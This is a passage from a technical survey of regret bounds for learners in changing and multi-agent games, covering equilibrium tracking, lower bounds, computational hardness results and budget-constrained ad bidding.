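| Gap D | Length of a test | Average wait for a test | Regret while waiting | Total test time in the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 16 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 16,384 |

A change that opens a gap of 1/4 goes undetected for a quarter as long as one that opens a gap of 1/16, so both add the same regret. Tests for the smallest gaps take the most time, of order 2^(3n/4) episodes. The equilibrium's error adds regret of the same order, since each of the 2ⁿ episodes loses up to 2^(−n/4). If learning an equilibrium to error ε takes c/ε² episodes, reaching an error of 2^(−n/4) takes only about c·2^(n/2). The block's regret therefore stays at order 2^(3n/4) if the game doesn't change.

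It remains to count the restarts. A test can fail only if the game has changed by at least about ℓ^(−1/4) during a segment of length ℓ between restarts. With J segments of length T/J, the total change is at least J(T/J)^(−1/4), and this cannot exceed Δ. Hence J is at most of order Δ^(4/5)T^(1/5). The regret of J segments is of order J^(1/4)T^(3/4), which gives

Δ^(1/5) T^(4/5).

If the game changes abruptly L times and stays fixed in between, J is at most of order L and the regret is L^(1/4)T^(3/4), even though the agents know neither L nor T. Not knowing the budget therefore raises the exponent of T, from 3/4 to 4/5, only when the game changes gradually.

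### How the number of agents enters

The schedule works with any learning algorithm, and the dependence on N comes from that algorithm. The table lists Jiang and colleagues' bounds for the version with a known budget. The numbers are for ten actions per agent, Δ = 1 and T = 10⁸, with constants omitted.

| Game and equilibrium | Order of regret | Per episode, N = 2 | Per episode, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
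| Two-player zero-sum, Nash | (2AΔ)^(1/4) T^(3/4) | 0.021 | – |
| General-sum, coarse correlated | (AΔ)^(1/4) T^(3/4) | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| General-sum, correlated | (A²Δ)^(1/4) T^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Potential, Nash | (N²AΔ)^(1/5) T^(4/5) | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| Congestion with F = 10 facilities, Nash | (N³F⁴Δ)^(1/4) T^(3/4) | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The exponent is 4/5 for potential games because the algorithm used there needs on the order of 1/ε³ episodes, rather than 1/ε², to learn an equilibrium. For a coarse correlated equilibrium in a general-sum Markov game, the factor in front of T^(3/4) is (H⁷S³AΔ)^(1/4). With H = S = A = 10 and Δ = 1, this factor is about 562, so the bound falls below the trivial loss of 10 per episode only after about ten million episodes.

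When the budget is unknown, the tests make the regret bound depend on N again, since the agents have to take turns looking for a better reply. Testing a coarse correlated equilibrium of a one-step game takes NA/ε² episodes, so c₂ = NA. In addition to the leading term, Δ^(1/5)T^(4/5), the full regret bound has a term of order c₂^(3/2)Δ^(2/5)T^(3/5) and a term proportional to c₂. For T = 10⁸ and the game above, the leading term is 0.025 per episode for any N, while the sum of all terms is 0.11 for two agents and 0.76 for ten. For ten agents, the leading term becomes the largest only after about 10¹⁵ episodes. The bound still grows polynomially with N, so the method avoids the curse of multi-agency, but only the leading term is independent of N.

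### When each player sees all its payoffs

With full-information feedback, there is nothing to test. Zhang and colleagues treat two players in a zero-sum matrix game whose payoffs change every round. They use three measures of change:

- P, the path length of the Nash equilibria, taking the sequence of equilibria that moves least.
- U, the sum of the squared largest changes in the payoffs from round to round.
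- W, the total distance of the payoff matrices from their average.

Their analysis extends the inequality for Optimistic Hedge to a moving benchmark. With step size η and constants α, β and γ, a player's dynamic regret against a benchmark of path length p is at most

(α/η)(1 + p) + ηβ Σ (change in its payoffs)² − (γ/η) Σ (its own shift)².

If each player's regret is measured against their equilibrium strategy for each round, the two regrets sum to at least zero, because an equilibrium strategy secures the value of its round whatever the opponent does. The negative terms in the regret bounds therefore cannot be larger in total than the positive ones, which limits how much the players' strategies can change in terms of how much the game changes.

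The best η depends on P, U and W, which nobody knows in advance. So, as in Ader, each player runs several copies of a learner with different step sizes and mixes their outputs. A million rounds takes ten copies. The mixing rule adds a penalty to each copy's loss for moving a lot, because one player's movement makes the other's forecast less accurate. The player also adds one dummy copy per action that always plays that action, because the proof needs these copies for the duality gap.

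If both players do this, each one's static regret is of order √(1 + U + min{P, W}), up to logarithmic factors. It stays at order √T even if the opponent does something else entirely. Writing Q for U + min{P, W}, the summed duality gap is at most of order

min{ T^(3/4)(1 + Q)^(1/4), √T · √(1 + Q^(3/2) + PQ) }.

It is therefore sublinear whenever Q is sublinear, and of order √T when the game does not change. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the bounds are tight.

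Anagnostides and colleagues show that plain optimistic gradient descent with a constant step size gives a better bound on the duality gap. The players' squared movements over the whole run sum to order 1 + P + U, and a player that makes only a short gradient step has little to gain by deviating. The squared gaps therefore also sum to order 1 + P + U, and the gaps to at most order √(T(1 + P + U)). The table compares the two bounds per round for T = 10⁶, when U is negligible and P is smaller than W.

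| Path length P of the equilibria | Optimistic gradient descent | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.18 |

The price is robustness. A constant step size gives no sublinear static regret bound against an arbitrary opponent.

Anagnostides and colleagues also replace P with a smaller quantity. Suppose the row player has two rows whose payoffs differ by 10⁻⁹, and which row is better alternates every round. The equilibrium then switches rows every round, so P is about 2T, but a player who never switches is always within 10⁻⁹ of equilibrium. The new measure lets the benchmark be a sequence of approximate equilibria and adds its movement to a constant times its errors. In this example, that sum is tiny. In general, the measure is never more than a constant times W, because an equilibrium of the average game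 is an approximate equilibrium of each round's game, with an error of at most twice the distance between the two games.

In potential games, ordinary gradient descent is enough to track an equilibrium. Each round's step raises the current potential function, as in a fixed game, and a change of game can lower the potential by at most the difference between the old and new functions. The squared gaps then add up to order 1 + V, where V is the total change in the potential.

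For general-sum games, Anagnostides and colleagues track correlated equilibria by adding a mediator who proposes a joint distribution over actions, while the players look for profitable deviations from it. This is a zero-sum game between the mediator and the players, so the earlier argument applies with the movement of the correlated equilibria in place of P. But the mediator needs a probability for every joint action, so the method again suffers from the curse of multi-agency.

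If the payoff functions are strongly curved and each game lasts for enough rounds, the bound depends on the sum of the squared sizes of the equilibrium's jumps instead of the sum of the sizes. A thousand jumps of 0.01 then add up to 0.1 instead of 10.

All these bounds weight every round equally, so they can hide a recent failure. If the players are at equilibrium for 999,000 rounds and then have a gap of 1 per round for the last 1,000, the average gap is only 0.001. *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives older gaps exponentially smaller weights. If the weights shrink by 1% per round, the weighted average gap is almost 1. The paper gives conditions under which this measure tends to zero, so that play follows the moving equilibrium. These results also cover players who observe only the values of their payoff functions and estimate gradients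 from small differences.

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) gives a tracking result for more than two players. The result holds for monotone games, which include convex–concave games, when the equilibrium's path length grows more slowly than T.

### Players who compete with a few changes of action

In a changing game, low static regret no longer guarantees sensible joint play, because even the best fixed action may be a bad one for much of the run. Crippa, Gur and Light (2025) make this point about online advertising and retail markets in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems*, arguing that the play of algorithms with low static regret no longer corresponds to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

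A weaker goal is for each player to do nearly as well as the best sequence of actions with a limited number of changes. This benchmark lies between those of static regret and full dynamic regret. In the four-round cycle of matching pennies, sticking to one side over any stretch of rounds would have earned either player at most 2 more than it actually earned. A sequence with 100 changes has 101 such stretches, so each player's regret against it over 10,000 rounds is at most 202, whereas its full dynamic regret is 10,000.

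Crippa and colleagues show that players with bandit feedback can track the coarse correlated equilibria of a changing game by restarting an ordinary no-regret algorithm on a schedule. Exp3S, a bandit version of exponential weights, also works. It keeps shifting a little weight to every action, so an action that was bad for a long time can recover quickly.

The restart argument gives a rough estimate of the error from tracking a changing game. Suppose every agent restarts a bandit version of exponential weights every B rounds. With ten actions, each agent's regret in a block is at most 12.6√B by Hartline's bound. If the game changes by v inside the block, the block's average joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium of any game in the block, up to an error of 12.6/√B + 2v. Weighting each block's error by its length gives a total of at most 12.6T/√B + 2BΔ. For Δ = 1 and the best B, the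 average error per round is at most 0.13 over a million rounds and 0.028 over a hundred million. The bound on total error grows as T^(2/3), the same rate as for a single learner, and doesn't depend on N.

In the T^(3/4) result of Jiang and colleagues, the policy of almost every episode has to be near equilibrium, while here only the average play of a block does. A platform that needs only good long-run averages can use the block-average guarantee. The navigation app needs the per-episode guarantee if each driver checks that day's route.

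### How much of the gap is necessary

Jiang and colleagues pose the best possible regret in changing games as an open question. If only agent 1's action affects any reward, dynamic equilibrium regret is agent 1's ordinary dynamic regret, so the single-learner lower bound of order (AΔ)^(1/3)T^(2/3) applies. For Markov games, the same argument gives the lower bound of Mao and colleagues, (SAΔ)^(1/3)H^(4/3)T^(2/3). The question is whether any rate between T^(2/3) and T^(3/4) is achievable.

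For a few agents, a short calculation that is not in the paper bounds how much any agent can gain by deviating. Suppose the agents share all observations and estimate the reward of every joint action. They add an uncertainty bonus that makes each estimate at least the true reward, then play a coarse correlated equilibrium of this optimistic game. A deviating agent earns at most the deviation's value in the optimistic game. Because the agents play an equilibrium of that game, this is at most the joint policy's optimistic value, which exceeds its true value by at most twice the average bonus. The possible gain is therefore small whenever the agents have good estimates for the joint actions they play. In the game of (a, b), they never have to keep playing a bad pair to test it.

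Over B episodes, the bonuses add up to order √(A^N B), and restarting every B episodes gives regret of order (A^N Δ)^(1/3)T^(2/3). For ten actions, Δ = 1 and T = 10⁸, this bound is 0.010 per episode for two agents, compared with 0.018 for the learn-then-commit cycle. It is 0.022 for three agents and too large to be useful for ten. In these bounds, avoiding the table of joint actions raises the dependence on T from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4).

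Some games allow both. In a congestion game, agents choose among F shared facilities, and a facility's payoff depends on how many use it. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues adapt Nash-UCB to such games when they drift. Over B episodes with total change v, its regret is of order NF^(3/2)√B + NFBv. They use it only to learn an equilibrium to commit to. If the agents instead restarted it every B episodes, the same bound would give regret of order NF^(4/3)Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). With two agents, ten facilities and T = 10⁸, that is 0.09 per episode instead of 0.17, although the new bound grows like N instead of N^(3/4).

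An exponent of 3/4 can be unavoidable in a related problem, the dueling bandit, where a single learner picks two options per round and sees only which one wins. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) scores an option by its average chance of beating the others, so finding the best one may require rounds with bad options. Even in a fixed environment, the regret is at least of order T^(2/3). With a variation budget V, the lower bound contains a term of order V^(1/4)T^(3/4). This term comes from the usual block construction. If the problem changes every B rounds, the regret is of order B^(−1/3) per round, and if each change is of that size, the changes use T·B^(−4/3) of the budget. Setting this equal to V and solving for B gives the exponent 3/4. The same construction would work for games if learners without a joint-action table had to lose order T^(2/3) in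 a fixed game, which is unproven. Jiang and colleagues ask instead whether an equilibrium learner could have low regret while it learns.

The known lower bounds for two players in a fixed zero-sum game either concern measures other than dynamic regret or apply only to particular learning rules. According to *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026), a learner that sees its own reward but not the opponent's action must have Nash-value regret of order √T, even if the game is one of a finite list of 2 × 2 games. With full information, *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* proves that a learning rule built on Optimistic Hedge with step size η has dynamic regret of at least about (ln m)(ln T)/(2η) in some game with m actions. For m = 10, η = 1/2 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this is about 32.

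In their work on uninformed learners in Markov games, Liu and colleagues keep the game fixed and let the opponent's policies change. They reanalyse a version of V-learning that runs in epochs, with a parameter η controlling how fast the epochs grow. Its regret against the empirical Nash-value benchmark is of order ηC + √(T/η), where C measures how much the opponent's policies vary. η should be small when the opponent changes a lot and 1 when the opponent is steady. The best choice, η = T^(1/3)/C^(2/3), gives order (CT)^(1/3) once C exceeds √T. Since C is unknown, the final algorithm adjusts η and restarts as evidence of change builds up. It needs no equilibrium tests because it only has to control the learner's own regret, against a benchmark that becomes easier as the opponent varies more.

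## Where sublinear regret is impossible or exponentially slow

Every sublinear bound so far requires other agents that change slowly or follow a known rule, a game that changes little, or a weak benchmark. Without such restrictions, learning can fail because collecting the necessary information takes exponentially many episodes, or because no efficient algorithm can compute a good policy from the available information.

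### An opponent with a secret code

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) showed that if the learner cannot see the opponent's actions, its regret against the best fixed policy can be exponential in the episode length H. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, proved that even if the learner sees the actions, static regret is still at least of order min{T, 2^H} in a game with a constant number of states and actions. Their opponent plays the same policy with memory in every episode, and the benchmark contains only Markov policies.

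In a simple example, the learner presses one of two buttons at each of H steps. The opponent has a secret code of H presses, and its moves reveal nothing until the end, when it grants a reward of 1 if the learner has pressed the whole code. The Markov policy that presses the right button at each step earns 1 in every episode. A failed attempt rules out only one of 2^H codes, so the learner fails about 2^(H−1) times on average, which is about 524,000 episodes for H = 20 and 537 million for H = 30. If the right code only makes the reward slightly more likely, the usual lower bound for a bandit with 2^H options applies, and the regret is of order √(2^H·T) once T exceeds 2^H. For H = 20 and T = 10⁸, this is about 0.1 per episode.

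The opponent in the proof can simulate any decision process whose state is hidden from the learner. The opponent remembers the whole episode, so it can draw each new observation with the right probability and move the game to the state that represents that observation. Learning in such processes takes exponentially many episodes in the worst case.

The problem remains even when the opponent has no memory. In another construction, the opponent draws one of H Markov policies at random at the start of each episode. The learner cannot see which one was drawn, and this hidden draw takes the place of the hidden state. Regret is then at least of order min{T, 2^H}/H.

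If the opponent instead reveals its whole policy after each episode, an algorithm by Liu, Wang and Jin has regret of order √(H⁴S²AT), measured against Markov policies, even if the opponent's policies have memory. Here A is the number of action pairs. With ten states, ten steps and four actions for each player, the bound is 4,000√T, which falls below the trivial bound of 10T after 160,000 episodes.

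The exponential lower bound applies again when the benchmark policies have memory, even if the opponent plays only deterministic Markov policies and reveals them. For example, suppose the opponent shows a random sequence of heads and tails over 30 steps, then makes a last move that the learner must match, and that each sequence always has the same last move. A policy that stores the last move for each of the roughly one billion sequences wins every episode, while the learner has to guess whenever a sequence is new to it. Nearly every sequence in the first million episodes is new, so the learner loses about half of those episodes.

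### Enough information but too much computation

A learner can lack the computing power to achieve sublinear regret even if it knows the game and sees its partner's policy after each episode. Radanovic and colleagues prove this for a partner whose policy may change by a constant amount in every episode.

The argument starts from a prediction problem called online agnostic parity learning. In each round, the learner sees n bits and predicts a label. It competes with the best rule that predicts whether the sum of a fixed subset of the bits is odd. The labels may be noisy or even arbitrary.

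The parity problem reduces to the following game. The state holds the step number and a running bit, which starts at 0. At step i, agent 1 either includes or skips the i-th input bit. The partner's policy encodes the example, so the running bit flips if agent 1 includes an input bit equal to 1. At the end, the agents earn 1 if the running bit equals the label. A fixed policy that includes exactly the positions in some subset computes the parity of the input bits in that subset. If agent 1 had an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret, one could solve the parity problem efficiently by running its policy on each new example and using the final bit as the prediction.

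The lower bound is purely computational. Hedge over all subsets has regret of at most 2√(Tn ln 2), or 0.017 per episode for n = 100 and a million episodes, but it needs 2^100 (about 10³⁰) weights. The best known algorithm takes time 2^O(n/log n) even when all examples arrive in advance.

Liu, Wang and Jin show that sublinear regret can be computationally hard under even milder conditions. The learner knows the game, competes only with Markov policies, and faces an opponent that draws from a small, known set of Markov policies and reveals each draw. Their algorithm achieves regret of order √T in this setting but is not computationally efficient, and they prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can achieve sublinear regret.

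### When every agent learns independently

Arbitrary opponents are a pessimistic model of other learners, and in repeated games self-play gives much smaller regret than play against worst-case opponents. However, Foster and colleagues proved that in Markov games no efficient algorithm gives every agent sublinear static regret when all the agents run it independently. This holds even if one central program chooses all the agents' policies, as long as the agents randomise independently within each episode.

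The proof embeds a one-shot game in a Markov game. The agents play the one-shot game H times per episode, with payoffs divided by H, and the state records their last joint action. Suppose they have played T joint policies with low regret. Then no agent can gain much by committing to a policy of its own while the others follow a joint policy drawn at random from those T.

A deviating agent that knows the list of T policies but not which one was drawn can predict the opponent's next action by averaging the T policies, with more weight on those that have predicted the episode well so far. Its total prediction error over the episode, measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most ln T for any episode length H, so its average error in probability per step is at most √(ln T/(2H)).

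| Steps per episode | Average error, T = 10⁶ | Average error, T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.18 (no information) |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.0083 | 0.012 |

In a long episode, the deviating agent soon responds almost as well as if it knew which policy it faced. If the agents were never close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, one of them could gain substantially by deviating, which contradicts low regret. So at least one of the T policies prescribes an approximate Nash equilibrium in some state and step, and a program can find it by checking every state, step and episode. An efficient low-regret learning algorithm would therefore solve a PPAD-hard problem efficiently.

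Static regret against a benchmark with memory is close to dynamic regret, because one fixed policy can adapt to each episode's opponents during the episode.

The two-agent theorem covers agents that play Markov policies. If the agents' policies may have memory, they could discourage deviations by punishing them, as tit-for-tat does, and low regret would no longer imply equilibrium play. Foster and colleagues therefore add a third player, the kibitzer, who advises one of the other players to switch to a particular action. The kibitzer earns what that player would gain by switching, and the player loses the same amount. The kibitzer can earn at least 0 whatever the others do, so they cannot punish it for finding profitable deviations. The case of two agents with memory is open. This proof strategy would not carry over directly, because a polynomial-time algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium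 in infinitely repeated two-player games.

The paper's statistical lower bound applies to games whose rules the agents don't know. An algorithm needs 2^Ω(N) queries, where N is the number of agents, to give every agent average regret below order 1/N, unless the number of episodes T is itself exponential in N. This holds even with unlimited computing power and queries that return the exact rewards and transition probabilities for a joint action. The numbers of states, steps and actions per agent in the hard games grow only polynomially with N. In a one-state game with bandit feedback, by contrast, each agent can keep its regret at order √(AT) for any N. The statistical barrier disappears for a small fixed number of agents, because they can estimate the whole game.

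These results also apply to V-learning, whose guarantee covers only a policy assembled after training. Unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved efficiently, the policies its agents play during training cannot all have sublinear regret. The theorem does not cover the assembled policy because the agents share random draws, and writing that policy as a mixture of independent policies could take up to about T^(THS) of them. If agents may share randomness in every episode, sublinear regret becomes almost trivial to achieve, because they can compute one coarse correlated equilibrium and keep playing it.

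### Why the sublinear results still hold

The T^(3/4) bound of Erez and colleagues for self-play does not contradict these impossibility results because it covers only deviations to Markov policies, while Foster and colleagues also consider deviations to policies with memory.

Suppose two players play matching pennies ten times per episode, and the state records only the step number. Player 2 shows heads with probability 0.8 in odd-numbered episodes and 0.2 in even-numbered ones. Player 1 always mixes evenly, so player 2 cannot change its own expected payoff. Player 1 earns 0 on average, as it would have with any other Markov policy. Both therefore have zero regret against Markov policies.

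But player 1 could have counted player 2's moves in each episode and played the side it had seen more often. This single policy earns about 4.4 per episode, so player 1's regret against policies with memory is about 44,000 after 10,000 episodes. The best response to player 2's policy in each episode earns 6, so player 1's dynamic regret is 60,000.

| Result | Deviations that count | Average regret ε |
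|---|---|---|
| Erez and colleagues | Markov policies | Polynomially many episodes |
| Yorulmaz and colleagues | All policies | Order (C/ε)^(H+1/3) episodes |
| Foster and colleagues | All policies | Not possible in polynomial time for small ε |

The second row is also consistent with the third, because Yorulmaz and colleagues need a number of episodes exponential in H, and Foster and colleagues' theorem for two agents holds for every T up to exp(ε²√n/32), where n bounds the size of the game.

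### Competing with the value of the game

A learner facing an arbitrary opponent can still aim for the Nash value V*, the most it can guarantee against anyone. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* gave the first sublinear bound on this Nash-value regret for an unknown game, of order T^(2/3). Its algorithm is a version of V-learning, and the bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has.

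For several years T^(2/3) was the best known worst-case rate. The adaptive algorithm of Liu, Luo and colleagues has a regret bound of order (CT)^(1/3) when the opponent's policies vary by a large amount C, and one of order √(LT) when the opponent switches policies L times. With ten switches in a million episodes, the second bound is about 3,200, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3). But C can be as large as order T, and if the opponent also switches constantly, the bound is again of order T^(2/3).

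A running estimate of a state's value lags behind changes in the opponent's policy. Suppose a state at the second step has a loss of 0 on each of the first 990,000 visits and 1 on each of the last 10,000. The running average only reaches 0.01. Over those last 10,000 visits, the estimates passed to the first-step learner add up to about 50, while the real loss is 10,000, so the learner has little reason to avoid the state. Forgetting faster reduces this lag but forces the learner to relearn its local decisions from noisy data. With a memory of W episodes, the lag and the relearning add regret of order W and T/√W respectively, which are equal at W = T^(2/3). Liu, Luo and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for the earlier algorithm with a fixed rate of forgetting, even if the opponent changes its policy only once.

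Their algorithm from November 2026 reaches √T regret by keeping many complete tables of predicted losses instead of one running estimate per state. Each table has its own action probabilities, and the learner shifts weight towards tables whose predictions fit the losses it observes. It can weight the tables differently in each state, and it chooses these weights so that predictions at successive steps stay nearly consistent, whatever transitions the opponent might cause. This keeps the estimates used for learning from drifting away from the loss of the whole episode.

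The regret is of order H^(3/2)·M·√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where M is the number of state-step pairs. For ten states, ten steps and four actions, that is about 6,300√T, which falls below the trivial loss after about 400,000 episodes. The known lower bound is 200√T. But over a million episodes, the algorithm would have to store about 10^596 tables. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the √T rate.

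### Opponents that react

Policy regret compares the learner with a fixed policy, accounting for how the opponent would have reacted to that policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show which restrictions on the opponent make this benchmark learnable. An opponent with unlimited memory can force linear regret. Limiting its memory to the learner's last m policies is not enough if the way it responds may change between episodes. Even an opponent that ignores the learner (m = 0) can force regret of order √(T(SA/L)^L) if it has L policies, by the same hidden-draw construction as above. With S = L = H, this becomes √(T·A^H).

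Regret can still be exponentially large when the opponent's response rule never changes. If the opponent reacts to each of the learner's policies in an unrelated way, the learner has to try every policy, and the regret is at least of order min{T, A^(SH)}. With S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and H = 10 steps, A^(SH) is about 10⁶⁰.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a condition called consistency, under which the opponent responds similarly to similar policies. What the learner finds out about one policy then helps it predict the response to others. For an opponent that reacts only to the learner's current policy, their first algorithm has policy regret of order

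H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT),

where B is the number of the opponent's actions. With S = H = 10 and A = B = 4, the bound falls below the trivial loss after about 930,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For longer memories the rate is still √T, but the bound also grows as the least-visited reachable state becomes rarer.

Repeated policy regret compares the learner with a strategy that may itself react to the history of play. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that this regret can be sublinear only if the comparison strategy changes slowly and neither it nor the opponents recall the past perfectly. Limiting memory to the last few rounds isn't enough, because a player can encode old information in its recent actions. Sublinear regret can be impossible even with a memory of one round.

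The replacement assumption is that memory fades. If two histories agree on the last ℓ rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(ℓ+1)). For γ = 0.1 and ℓ = 2, the difference is at most about 0.1%.

Under this condition they bound a weaker, local regret, which considers changing the strategy in one round at a time. For N players with J joint actions, a learner that looks back m rounds has average local regret of order

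J^(m+1)·√(P/T) + ((2N + 1)γ)^(m+1),

where P is the path length of the comparison strategy. With two players, four joint actions and γ = 0.01, looking back one round brings the second term below 0.01. The first term then needs about 2.6 million rounds for each unit of P. With γ = 1/8, the learner must look back nine rounds, and the requirement rises to about 10¹⁶ rounds per unit, ignoring constants.

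The full regret can also be bounded if the opponents change slowly. The average regret is then at most ε once the number of rounds T is at least of order Δ/ε⁴, where Δ is the total change in the opponents' and the comparison strategies. If Δ grows like √T, as it can when the opponents run Hedge, the regret bound is of order T^(7/8). This theorem also requires every player to keep some minimum probability on every action.

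### Bidders with budgets

Automated bidding for online advertisements is a practical example of many learners affecting one another. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Advertisers commonly use pacing, where they multiply each item's value by a factor that they adjust over time to stay within a budget or reach a target return on spending. Regret compares a bidder's purchases with the best set of items it could have bought in hindsight, given everyone else's bids and its own budget or return target.

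Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) prove in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* that no efficient pacing system can give all n bidders sublinear regret while respecting their limits, unless PPAD-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms. In some markets, at least one bidder's regret or violation of its limit exceeds a constant times T/n^ε, for any ε > 0. The result holds even if the advertising platform coordinates all the pacing factors. It applies when the number of auctions T is polynomial in n. With exponentially many auctions, the bidders could find an equilibrium by brute force and then stick to it.

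The proof rests on an inequality that makes instability costly. For a bidder with a budget and pacing factor α, let μ = 1/α − 1, which acts as the price the bidder puts on its own money. If the bidder stays within its budget and a curvature condition holds with constant σ, then its regret is at least

(σ/2) Σₜ (μₜ − average μ)²,

minus at most the largest possible value of one item. Suppose a bidder's factor alternates between 0.4 and 0.67, so that μ alternates between 1.5 and 0.5. With σ = 0.1, its regret is at least about 0.0125 per auction, however long it keeps bidding. Low regret for everyone therefore requires nearly constant factors. Yang, Kumar and Kroer show how to extract an approximate pacing equilibrium from such a history, and finding one is PPAD-hard.

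In matching pennies, two Hedge players could circle the equilibrium forever and still have small static regret, but in simulated auctions with three bidders, the cycling itself causes static regret. When bidder 1 bids more, bidder 2 pays a higher price and bids less. Bidder 3 then pays less and bids more, which raises bidder 1's price and makes it bid less. The bids keep cycling and every bidder's regret grows linearly, even with step sizes of order 1/√T.

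### What the hardness results assume

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Exponential regret against hidden codes and hidden draws | None |
| Lower bounds on policy regret | None |
| Exponentially many queries in the number of agents | None |
| Independent learning, two agents with Markov policies | PPAD ≠ P |
| Independent learning, three agents with memory | No efficient randomised algorithm for all of PPAD |
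| Bidding with budgets or return targets | No efficient randomised algorithm for PPAD-hard problems |
| Partner that changes by a constant amount | Agnostic parity learning is hard |
| Independent learning with constant average regret | Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD |

The last row needs care because the original Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, was refuted in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites discussions of how to salvage arguments that relied on it. The version for PPAD concerns a different problem, End-of-Line. Two circuits describe a large directed graph by computing each node's predecessor and successor. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. The hypothesis is that this takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the length of the circuits' description and the tilde allows for logarithmic factors.

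The refutation does not automatically disprove the hypothesis for PPAD. A circuit of size proportional to n can check a proposed answer to End-of-Line, so the problem can be written as a 3-SAT formula with order n variables. A 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^(n/g(n)) therefore solves End-of-Line in time of roughly the same form. Because of the logarithmic factors, this disproves the hypothesis only if g grows faster than every power of log n. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) still uses the hypothesis to argue that finding even a constant-accuracy Nash equilibrium takes more than polynomial time.

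If the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD failed, one of Foster and colleagues' corollaries would no longer be proved. It says that efficient independent learners cannot even get every agent's average regret below some fixed constant. Their main theorems rule out average regret that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game, and assume only that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithms. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would not give a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD. The same is true of the bidding result. The parity reduction likewise assumes only that parity has no polynomial-time algorithm, and the best known algorithm for parity was already subexponential.

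## What a multi-agent factor does to a sublinear bound

Even where sublinear regret is possible, other learners can make an agent wait much longer for a small average loss. Suppose an agent's regret over T episodes is at most C·T^β, with β below 1. Its average regret is then at most C·T^(β−1), which falls to ε once T reaches

(C/ε)^(1/(1−β)).

A regret bound of CT^β over T episodes guarantees an average regret of at most ε once T reaches (C/ε)^(1/(1−β)). For C = 1 and ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 episodes at β = 1/2, a million at β = 2/3 and a hundred million at β = 3/4. If the other learners multiply the bound by a factor of M, the required number of episodes grows by a factor of M^(1/(1−β)).

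| Growth of the regret bound | Extra episodes, M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| T^(2/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| T^(3/4) | 16 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |
| T^(5/6) | 64 times | 1 million times | 10¹² times |
| T^(8/9) | 512 times | 10⁹ times | 10¹⁸ times |

A factor can therefore make a bound much weaker without changing its order of growth. If one program chooses the actions of ten agents with five actions each, its √T bound is about 1,400 times that of a program with one such agent, and it needs about two million times as many episodes to guarantee the same average regret. An extra factor of ln T raises the number of episodes a √T bound needs to reach an average of 0.01 from 10,000 to about 2.1 million.

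### Factors that grow with T

A factor that does not depend on T leaves the bound sublinear. A factor that grows like T^γ turns a bound of order T^β into one of order T^(β+γ), which is sublinear only if β + γ is below 1.

Such growth usually comes from the path length of the other agents' policies. In a repeated game, the sum-of-changes inequality implies that an agent's variation budget is at most the others' total path length L. A restarting learner with noisy feedback then has dynamic regret of order T^(2/3)L^(1/3). The next table compares this with the √T regret of a single learner in a fixed game, for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

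| Others' path length L | Regret bound | Factor over √T | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | T^(2/3) | 10 | 0.01 |
| T^(1/4) | T^(3/4) | 32 | 0.032 |
| T^(1/2) | T^(5/6) | 100 | 0.10 |
| T^(3/4) | T^(11/12) | 316 | 0.32 |
| T | T | 1,000 | 1 |

In the last row, the other agents shift by a constant amount every round, and more rounds do not lower the average.

A large multiplying factor can matter more in practice than a worse exponent. For example, a bound of T^(3/4) stays below a bound of 100√T until T reaches 100 million.

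### When the factor measures a real cost

The multi-agent factor is a ratio between two upper bounds, so it depends on which single-learner bound is the denominator. When ten players with two actions each all use Ha and Luo's adaptive version of Optimistic Hedge, each player's static regret is at most about 11,200. A learner whose payoffs never change has regret of order ln 2, which makes the factor about 16,000. Ordinary Hedge against arbitrary payoffs has a bound of 1,665 after a million rounds, which makes the factor 6.7, and 52,700 after a billion, which makes it 0.21.

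A large factor may also reflect a weak proof. When the learner cannot see its opponent's actions, the long-standing T^(2/3) bound on Nash-value regret exceeded the best lower bound, √T, by a factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 at a million episodes. The T^(2/3) guarantee was no better against an opponent that never changed its policy, although learners in a fixed environment can achieve √T. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues removed this weakness with a version of V-learning that has regret of order √T against a fixed opponent, but their worst-case bound was still of order T^(2/3). A separate paper from November 2026, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, lowered the worst-case bound to √T, but its algorithm needs an impossible amount of memory.

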